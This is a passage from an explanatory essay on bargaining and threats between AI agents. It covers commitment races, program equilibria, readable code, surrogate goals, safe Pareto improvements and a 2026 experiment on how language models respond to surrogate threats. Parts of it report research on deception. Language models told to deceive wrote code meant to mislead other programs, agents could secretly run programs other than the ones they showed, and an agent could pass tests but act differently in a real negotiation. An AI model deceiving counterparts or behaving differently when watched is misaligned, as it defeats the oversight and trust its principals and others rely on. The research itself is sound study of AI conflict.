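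Repeating a test many times does not solve this problem. League and Dawson point out that a thousand runs of one model precisely measure how that model behaves in that game, but cannot reveal a bias that affects every run. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history could give consistent answers and still be a poor guide to a new crisis.

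The results are more useful as a warning about instructions. Telling an agent to win a dispute by a fixed date combines the two conditions that accompanied the most escalation in these games. Before deploying an agent with such instructions, a company or government could test them with and without the deadline, and with an agreed settlement as a possible outcome.

An opponent could run such tests too, which isn't possible with people. Suppose the target in the punishment example knows which model the threatener's agent uses. The target runs a copy 200 times, and the copy punishes a refusal in 20 of those runs. The estimated risk of punishment is 10%, below the target's critical risk of 20%, so the target refuses. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the target knows the agent's instructions. In League and Dawson's game, a single new objective turned a peaceful crisis into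 a nuclear one.

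## When both sides can bind themselves

A commitment device is most useful to a side whose opponent lacks one. When both sides have one, each may bind itself in the hope that the other will not. In the earlier example of public pledges, each leader promised the public 60% of the same territory, and war followed even though both would have accepted half.

### Commitments that clash

Suppose two sides must divide 100. Before they talk, each can try to commit to accepting no less than 80, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. If only one side's attempt works, the other side has to settle for 20. If neither works, they split the 100 evenly. If both work, there is no deal and both sides get nothing. The table shows what a side gets on average.

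| | Other side holds back | Other side tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 35 |
| Try to commit | 65 | 37.5 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. Both therefore try, a quarter of cases end in deadlock, and each side expects 37.5 instead of 50.

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) turned this idea of Schelling's into a formal model in which each side knows how much it would lose by going back on its demand, but the other side doesn't. According to the summary of the main results in Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), disagreement can occur, and every equilibrium carries some risk of it if backing down is unlikely to bring a large loss.

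The example shows why unreliable commitments lead to clashes. If each attempt sticks with probability *q*, a side that holds back while the other tries to commit gets 50 − 30*q* on average. If both try, each gets 50 × (1 − *q*²), which is more when *q* is below 0.6. Below that level, the other side's attempt is likely enough to fail that trying to commit is worth the risk of a clash.

When a commitment has more than a 60% chance of sticking, the game becomes chicken, in which each side wants to commit if the other holds back and to hold back if the other commits. At 90%, a side that commits alone expects 77 and its opponent 23, and they always reach a deal. But nothing in the game determines which side should hold back. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, 36% of cases end in deadlock and each side expects only 32.

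The threshold of 0.6 applies to a demand of 80. If the other side claims the whole 100 and its commitment sticks, a side gets nothing even if it holds back, so it risks nothing by claiming everything too. If both do so, neither has a reason to change its plan, however reliable the commitments are, as long as they can fail. If each commitment has a 90% chance of sticking, 81% of cases would end in deadlock and each side would get 9.5 on average. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* reports that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that such clashes may be unavoidable when negotiators can try to commit only before the talks and may not succeed.

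Very weak commitments do little harm. Tatur proved in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that gives two equal sides an even split. Commitments that wear off also do less damage than permanent ones. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model (*Tough negotiations*, 2014), both sides start with incompatible demands and reach a deal once one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

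*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reports that, with more than two parties, a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree but never exists under majority rule. Majority rule probably prevents this waste because a majority can make a deal without a member who demands too much.

In one version of the experiment by Chlass and Miettinen, people handled the problem better than theory predicts. A proposer and a responder had €12 to divide, and both could first bind themselves with commitments that never failed. If their commitments clashed, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In theory, the responder should commit to claiming €10 and the proposer should make no commitment. Instead, both tended to commit to an even split, and in the late rounds pairs lost almost none of the money to deadlock. However, an even split is an obvious compromise when dividing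 cash, and many disputes have no obvious compromise.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems might rush to bind themselves before thinking through the results. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has a strong enough reason to protect its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

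"First" here refers to what each agent knows when it commits, not to when it commits. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each can irrevocably commit to demanding 80. If A studies B before deciding and finds that B has committed, A settles for 20. If B expects A to look first, B has good reason to commit. A can prevent this by committing before it looks, but if B does the same, both get nothing. An agent can gain by staying ignorant of its rival. An agent that predicts its rival's commitment and adapts to it is in the weaker position, even if the rival has not committed yet.

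Even a commitment to resist bullying can start a fight. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One objects to demands for more than it would concede under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

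These rules can give different answers. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and the first can use all 100 but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 67 and the second 33. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, each treats the other as a bully and they fight.

Some object that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that agents would weigh the value of thinking longer against the advantage of committing early, and would commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Another objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are rare among people today. But an AI system might be able to bind itself just by changing its code, and it might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain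 that the problem is serious and does not expect disaster by default.

A target can also make excessive demands unprofitable. If B demands 80 and A thinks 50 is fair, A can accept with a probability slightly below 50/80, or 62.5%. B then expects slightly less than 50, so it does better by asking for a fair share. In the computing example, the second system would accept a demand for 67 hours almost 75% of the time, so the two systems would fight in about a quarter of cases rather than always.

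This rule deters only agents that consider it before they commit. An agent already bound to demand 80 cannot ask for less, and both sides lose whenever A refuses. This is most likely to happen with agents that committed without checking how A would respond, and the race to commit encourages agents to skip that check.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an AI could resist the influence of its rivals' commitments by making its own before simulating those rivals. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

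### Programs that read each other

All these clashes involve commitments that do not depend on what the other side has committed to. A side could instead commit to a conditional rule, such as holding back if the other side does. People cannot easily prove that they follow such a rule, but a program's rule is in its code, which another program can read.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that will act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. In the first example above, where attempts to commit stick half the time, each side could submit this program:

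```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:
    hold back
otherwise:
    try to commit to 80
```

If both sides submit this program, both hold back and get 50. A side that submits any other program faces an opponent that tries to commit, so it gets at most 37.5. Neither side therefore has a reason to replace the program, although both would have tried to commit if they had chosen their actions directly.

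The program is fragile because it treats a harmless difference, such as an extra space, as hostile. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that instead look for mathematical proofs about each other. One, DupocBot, cooperates (here, holds back) only if it finds a proof, shorter than a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

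Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other that depends on the other's search. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that the two copies cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

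CupodBot, a more trusting program, does worse. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will not. Two copies of it refuse to cooperate, because a proof that they refuse would make them refuse. When CupodBot meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot takes advantage of it. Duclaux and colleagues proved the last result, which had been an open problem, and checked the proof by computer.

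### Which deal the programs enforce

In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a commitment folk theorem, which shows that suitable conditional commitments can make any achievable outcome an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others tried to punish it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that Kalai and his colleagues also considered a version in which players are free not to commit.

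In the division example, a side can always secure 37.5 by trying to commit. Two programs could therefore support either the even split or a deal based on a shared random signal. Under that deal, only A tries to commit in 80% of cases, and neither side does in the other 20%. A would average 62 and B 38. B would accept this because any other program would get B at most 37.5.

Having so many equilibria brings back the original problem. A wants both sides to submit the program that gives A 62, and B wants both to submit the one that gives B 62. If each submits its favourite, neither program recognises the other, both try to commit, and each side expects 37.5. Each side therefore has a reason to race to choose its program first, as it did before with its demand. It is also still an equilibrium for both sides to submit a program that always tries to commit, since neither could gain by changing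 its program alone.

Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues give some reason for optimism. They took eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with the same structure as the table above, and let the more successful ones become more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although only some of the equilibria had it, while others had none and one had partial cooperation. But the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, which treats both players equally, so the simulations do not show what would happen if the programs had to choose between 62–38 and 38–62.

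Readable programs can also make threats credible. In the punishment example, a threatener could submit a program that punishes every refusal, and a target that read it would comply. The target could instead submit a program that refuses every demand. If neither program adapts to the other, the target gets −100 and the threatener gets −50. A later section describes safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make such clashes less harmful without deciding who should give way.

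### Disclosing secrets on condition

Conditional programs could also deal with private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts with a case in which being able to prove one's strength does not prevent war. One country offers another a share of some territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country also has a weak point, which the first would attack if it knew where to look. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also find the weak point.

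Suppose the territory is worth 100, and war is worth 60 to the second country if its army is strong and 20 to the first. After an inspection, the first country would offer 60 to avoid war, but could then attack the weak point and leave the second country 15 worse off. A strong second country therefore refuses the inspection and fights.

A conditional program could admit the inspectors only if the first country's program would respond by offering 65 and leaving the weak point alone. The first country would keep 35, so both would do better than in a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such programs. Every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could expect when the others punished it.

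This removes an obstacle that Fey and Ramsay found in ordinary bargaining. In the earlier example where only B knew A's chance of winning, the two sides together needed 1.1 from a prize worth 1, because every type of B could pretend to be the strongest. If B's program reveals B's true type, B needs only 0.45 on average. A also needs 0.45, so they can always find a peaceful division.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that can cooperate with programs that are not exact copies of it. It runs the other side's program to see whether that program would disclose its information and cooperate. Two programs that ran each other might never stop, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If the chance is 1%, a side could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by switching to another program.

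Sharing code may expose secrets that a side wants to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what both agents' rules allowed, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to reveal more.

### How well agents can read code

Real programs may be too complex for exact proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate readers instead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability by asking models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers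 removed comments and class names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly all names in the code. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

Holding back can be worthwhile even if programs sometimes misread each other. Suppose each program in the division example misreads the other 12% of the time. Two programs that hold back when they predict the other will hold back would average 49.8 each. A program that always tried to commit would average 40.8 against one of them. Holding back remains worthwhile as long as programs misread each other less than about 39% of the time.

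This calculation assumes that mistakes are random, but a side that wanted to cheat would write code that is easy to misread. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for repeated games with access to their opponents' code, the models told to deceive sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead. They did not score much higher than their opponents, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population of deceptive agents could be as stable as a cooperative one.

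### Hidden changes

A side could also show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both sides can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are those of the original game. In the division example, a side could secretly replace its program with one that tries to commit, and expect 65 instead of 50. Both sides would have this incentive, so they would return to 37.5 each.

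Partial information can be enough for cooperation if it exposes most changes. In another simulation, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program an estimate of which of the eight programs it faced. The programs cooperated if they thought there was at least an 80% chance that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. No population reached full cooperation when the estimates removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but all did at 48%. When programs required certainty, only complete transparency was enough. The thresholds depend on the programs and the type of signal, but the results suggest that a small loss of transparency can end cooperation suddenly.

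Even honest disclosure may not reveal what an AI agent built on a neural network is committed to. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the agent's commitments may be implicit in a huge number of parameters, and that agents from different developers may not understand each other unless the developers plan for it.

Testing an agent from outside is easier than reading its code, but it can miss hidden changes. An agent can behave well on every test and differently in a real negotiation if it can tell the two apart. The blackmail tests described earlier suggest this is a real risk with language models.

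## Keeping a threat from being carried out

The target of a threat, or the designer of an agent that may be threatened, can try to make threats unprofitable by refusing to give in. Either can also accept that some threats will be made and arrange for them to do less harm when they fail.

### Refusing to give in

In the punishment example, the threatener gains 40 if the target complies and loses 50 if it has to punish a refusal. If the target visibly commits to never complying, the threatener can only lose 50 by making a threat, so it doesn't make one and the target keeps its 100.

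Committing to refuse fails against a threatener that committed itself first or that does not believe the target. The threatener then carries out the punishment, and the target gets −100 instead of the 60 it would have received by complying. If everyone would threaten a target known to give in, refusing is better on average only when fewer than 20% of threateners would go ahead anyway.

But the target does not have to refuse every time. If it refuses 45% of threats at random, the threatener's expected payoff is 0.55 × 40 − 0.45 × 50 = −0.5, so the threat is no longer worth making. If a threatener makes it anyway, the target gets −12 on average, instead of the −100 it would get by always refusing. This policy is better than always giving in as long as fewer than about 36% of threateners would still make the threat. However, the target has to know roughly how much the threatener loses by punishing.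 If that loss were only 20, the target would have to refuse more than two-thirds of the time.

Refusal policies also give threateners a reason to retaliate. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann warns that threateners lose when their targets become harder to coerce, so they might punish agents that adopt such policies to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann does not consider this objection decisive and thinks a firm commitment to refuse might still prove valuable.

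### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent that refuses all threats needs a rule for recognising them. Suppose an employee asks for a raise and says they will otherwise leave for a competitor. If the competitor pays more, the employee would gain by leaving and is only describing a real alternative. If the competitor pays less, leaving would hurt both sides, and the employee is making a threat. The employer hears the same words in both cases and may not know what the competitor pays. An employer that refused all such demands would lose employees it would rather have paid to keep.

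A reasonable test for a threat is whether the speaker would still carry out the act if the target could never give in. But the answer depends on private information, which the speaker has reason to misstate. Baumann thinks it is quite hard to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade, and suggests that training AI systems to do so may be an important safety problem.

Even researchers who study threats don't always distinguish them clearly from offers. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, gave language models examples of threats that it can be rational to give in to. One came from an employee who wanted a raise, and another from a competitor who would open a shop nearby unless it got a 15% discount. Opening the shop might be profitable anyway, in which case the competitor is offering to stay away in exchange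 for the discount.

### A bargaining rule that resists threats

Another approach is to find a bargaining rule under which nobody gains by acquiring new ways to hurt others. One proposal, published on the online forum LessWrong, is ROSE, short for random-order surplus extraction. It applies most simply to games in which the players can pay each other. Shares are calculated as if the players took the initiative in a random order, and the player with the initiative paid the others only the minimum they needed to go along with its plan. Each player receives the average of what it would get across all the possible orders.

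Suppose a factory owner can choose between two machines. The first is worth 10 to the owner and nothing to a neighbour, and the second is worth 4 to the owner and 20 to the neighbour. Under ROSE, the neighbour pays the owner 6 to choose the second machine, so the owner ends up with 10 and the neighbour with 14.

Suppose the owner acquires a device that can destroy 100 of the neighbour's wealth at no cost. The device does not make either machine more valuable to the owner, so the neighbour still pays 6. Under an older rule, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, the device would raise the owner's share from 17 to 67 and leave the neighbour with −43.

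ROSE gives less protection against conditional threats, such as the one in the punishment example or a device that works only if the neighbour refuses a demand. The threatener can still get something from such a threat, but how much depends on what it stands to gain, not on how much harm it can do. The rule also has trouble distinguishing conditional threats from conditional rewards, which is the same problem as in the hard bargain.

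ROSE can also give honest traders a bad deal. One reader pointed out that a baker would get about a cent for a loaf that is already baked and would otherwise be thrown away. To avoid this, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, so the players could still fight over which one to use. The rule also doesn't stop a threatener that has not accepted it.

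### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threats target something its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) does not care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 article. The center is a London research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems.

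In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so an extortionist could threaten to kill her. She therefore makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. The extortionist can now threaten to create the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over money, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody dies.

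The punishment example shows how much this could help. Suppose an agent represents the target and refuses 30% of threats, and the threatener carries out every refused threat. The target's expected payoff is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12, and the threatener's is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = 13.

Now the principal makes the agent respond to "comply or I will burn 50 of my own money" exactly as it would to the original threat. If the threatener switches to this threat, it still expects 13, because the threat succeeds just as often and the threatener loses just as much when it fails. But the principal keeps the full 100 after a refusal, and so expects 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72.

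| Agent's policy | Principal expects | Threatener expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 30% of threats | 12 | 13 |
| Refuses 30%, and the threat targets the surrogate goal | 72 | 13 |
| Always refuses, and nobody makes a threat | 100 | 0 |
| Always refuses, but the threatener goes ahead | −100 | −50 |

Always refusing is better for the principal than adopting a surrogate goal only if the chance that the threatener goes ahead is below 14%. The two can also be combined. Baumann suggests introducing the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for a later refusal policy would also fall on the surrogate.

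The goal must not distort the agent's behaviour when nobody is making a threat. Baumann therefore recommends basing the goal on something that almost never occurs naturally, or making the agent care about that thing only when it results from a threat. The second option again requires the agent to recognise threats.

### Will threats move to the surrogate?

The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. If the threatener suspects a trick, it will make the original threat and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate, so the method leaves the principal no better or worse off. Once Alice has her new goal, she has a reason to hide it, because publicising it invites threats. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it. A developer could instead build the goal into an AI system from the start and let others inspect or simulate the system,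 although inspection can miss hidden changes, as the discussion of readable programs showed.

The principal may also be tempted to cheat by having the agent refuse every time, because once threats are harmless, the principal gets 100 when the agent refuses and only 60 when it complies. A threatener that expected this would go back to the original punishment. The agent therefore has to keep giving in as often as it did before, even though this is no longer in its principal's interest.

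Even a threatener that trusts the agent has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat, since both threats are worth 13 to it. The designer could make the agent refuse original threats slightly more often, say 32% of the time. The original threat would then be worth 11.2 to the threatener, so it would do better to threaten to burn money. But if a threatener did not know about the surrogate goal and made the original threat, the principal's expected payoff would be 8.8 instead of 12.

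A threatener might also combine the two threats to put more pressure on the agent. To prevent this, Baumann suggests a surrogate that can grow without limit. If Alice disliked larger spheres more, an extortionist could strengthen the threat by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

### Will there be more threats?

A surrogate goal can encourage threats if the new threat is easier to make than the old one. For example, death threats are illegal, but making platinum spheres is not. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to be neutral, making threats neither more nor less attractive.

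Neutrality is difficult because threateners differ in ways the designer cannot see. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case where only the threatener knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance through damage to its reputation. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also treats this private information as a main obstacle.

Suppose carrying out the original punishment costs some threateners 50 and others only 20. If the agent takes a threat to burn 50 as seriously as the original threat, a low-cost threatener expects 22 from the original threat and 13 from threatening to burn money, so it does not switch. If the agent reacts just as strongly to a threat to burn 20, no threatener loses by switching, but high-cost threateners expect 22 from a threat instead of 13.

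When carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener less, people who would otherwise have stayed silent may make one. A threatener that would lose 100 by punishing the target expects 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2, so it makes no threat. If burning 50 had the same effect on the agent, the threatener would expect 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = 13 and would make the threat. The principal would then expect 72 instead of 100.

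With these numbers, the principal gains 60 from each threat the surrogate goal deflects and loses 28 from each new threat it creates, so the goal is worthwhile unless it creates more than about two new threats for every one it deflects. When the punishment is much worse than −100, as in a war, the principal can tolerate many more new threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalizes a wider class of methods that includes surrogate goals. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that replaces each possible outcome of the original game with one at least as good for every principal. An ordinary compromise has to be better than what each side expects without it, and there may be no such compromise if both sides expect to win. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem because it leaves neither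 side worse off, whichever would have won.

In one example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim it. The table lists the first country's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second country claims | Second country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First country claims | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

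The governments could tell their commissions to make claims without raising an army, but to treat two competing claims as if they were still worth −3 to each country. The commissions would then face the same choice as before, so they should decide the same way. But if both claimed the desert, there would be no war, and each country would get 1.

If each commission claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments do not need to know how often the commissions would claim the desert, because the change helps if the commissions clash and otherwise makes no difference. Each government's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an army could face an unarmed neighbour.

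The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a commission that knows there will be no war may take more risks, even if its instructions assign the same penalty to a clash.

Some safe Pareto improvements, including surrogate goals, require only one side to change its agent. This is useful to the target of a threat because the threatener has little reason to help it.

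Later work has looked for improvements in more games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can check afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players make payments. In a version of chicken, both players get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5.

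The players could instead write their choices on paper and commit to an arrangement that gives each of them half the usual payoff plus 2.5. A crash then gives each player −2, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. Neither player does worse in any outcome, and the strategic choice has not changed. The arrangement is possible because one player can concede instead, which gives the other 8, and the winner can give 3 of this back.

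Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that if players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, safe Pareto improvements exist in nearly every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments, made these improvements much more common.

### When each side would agree

A change that leaves everyone better off can still fail if one side thinks accepting it would weaken its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when players who submit readable programs would choose to adopt such a change.

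Programs that act for each side in a dispute can renegotiate. Each program computes the outcome if both sides follow their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement instead. Otherwise they keep to the original plans. Two countries could use this method to replace a war with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would.

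DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that every player does at least as well with such a program as with its original plan, if the player is certain that others will not punish its willingness to renegotiate. Not punishing it means that any program that does not end up renegotiating with the player's program responds to it exactly as it would to the original plan.

The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose, so their programs can offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one, and adjust the set to the program they face. A player must also be certain that adding fallback outcomes to its set will not make its opponent bargain harder. These fallbacks give the opponent no more than its worst efficient outcome or what it would have got anyway, whichever is better for the opponent. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other.

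Under these conditions, each player can get at least its own worst efficient outcome without giving up the chance of a better deal. In the punishment example, this guarantees the target at least 60 and the threatener at least 0, instead of −100 and −50. The guarantee is less useful when two sides can divide 100 however they like, because the worst efficient outcome for each is 0, which is no better than deadlock.

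The results also assume that the players choose their programs independently and can verify how each program would have responded to others. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, lists these assumptions as open problems in a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. It also acknowledges that the current algorithm offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

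Protection from conflict may also encourage bigger demands, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. A side that would have asked for 50% of a resource might ask for 60% if it no longer feared a war. The other side would then have good reason to reject the arrangement. The agenda considers requiring each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not joined the arrangement.

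This could make timing important. A principal that sets its agent's demands after it has stopped fearing the threats has little reason to be moderate. But if the agent sets the demands itself, and already has the surrogate goal when it does, it still has something to lose. A developer may therefore be too late if it adds surrogate goals only after its system has made other commitments.

### The 2026 experiment with language models

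Surrogate goals require an agent to treat a harmless threat exactly like a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, in what they believe is the first such experiment. They used GPT-4 to generate scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, which left 101. Each scenario pairs an ordinary threat with a surrogate threat, in which the threatener says it will burn as much of its own money as the ordinary threat would cost to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours.

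The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in, then compared its response to the surrogate threat with its usual response to the ordinary one. They tried three main methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained GPT-3.5 further on examples in which the answers to surrogate threats matched the answers to ordinary ones.
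- **Three steps:** One prompt asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, another asked the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third prompt, with no mention of surrogate goals, asked for a decision.

With the three-step method, the model decides whether to give in without knowing that the threat is harmless. A model that knew might be less willing to give in, and the same doubt applies to the commissions in the desert example.

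The researchers also tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model that took the surrogate goal too literally might, for instance, waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match with the usual response to threats | Typical change in the non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
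| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5 percentage points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the best overall results. Both it and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in general tests of ability, but simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of them, mainly because the model refused to answer more often. The three-step method worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

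In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore added instructions about when to give in, so the results do not show how the models would respond to threats without those instructions.

The experiment used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, all since replaced. Newer models would probably detect and rewrite threats more reliably. But they might also be better at recognising a rewritten threat, which would weaken the main advantage of the three-step method.

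No threatener took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to threatening it or make more threats because of it. The scenarios left out long negotiations, threats that affect third parties, and countermeasures by the target, such as answering negative advertisements with positive ones. Such countermeasures have no obvious equivalent when the threatener burns money.

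Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract using each kind of threat. A fuller test would let threateners choose between the original threat, the surrogate and no threat, and would vary their costs and what they know about the agent. If threateners usually chose the surrogate and made few additional threats, that would be much stronger evidence that the method protects the principal.
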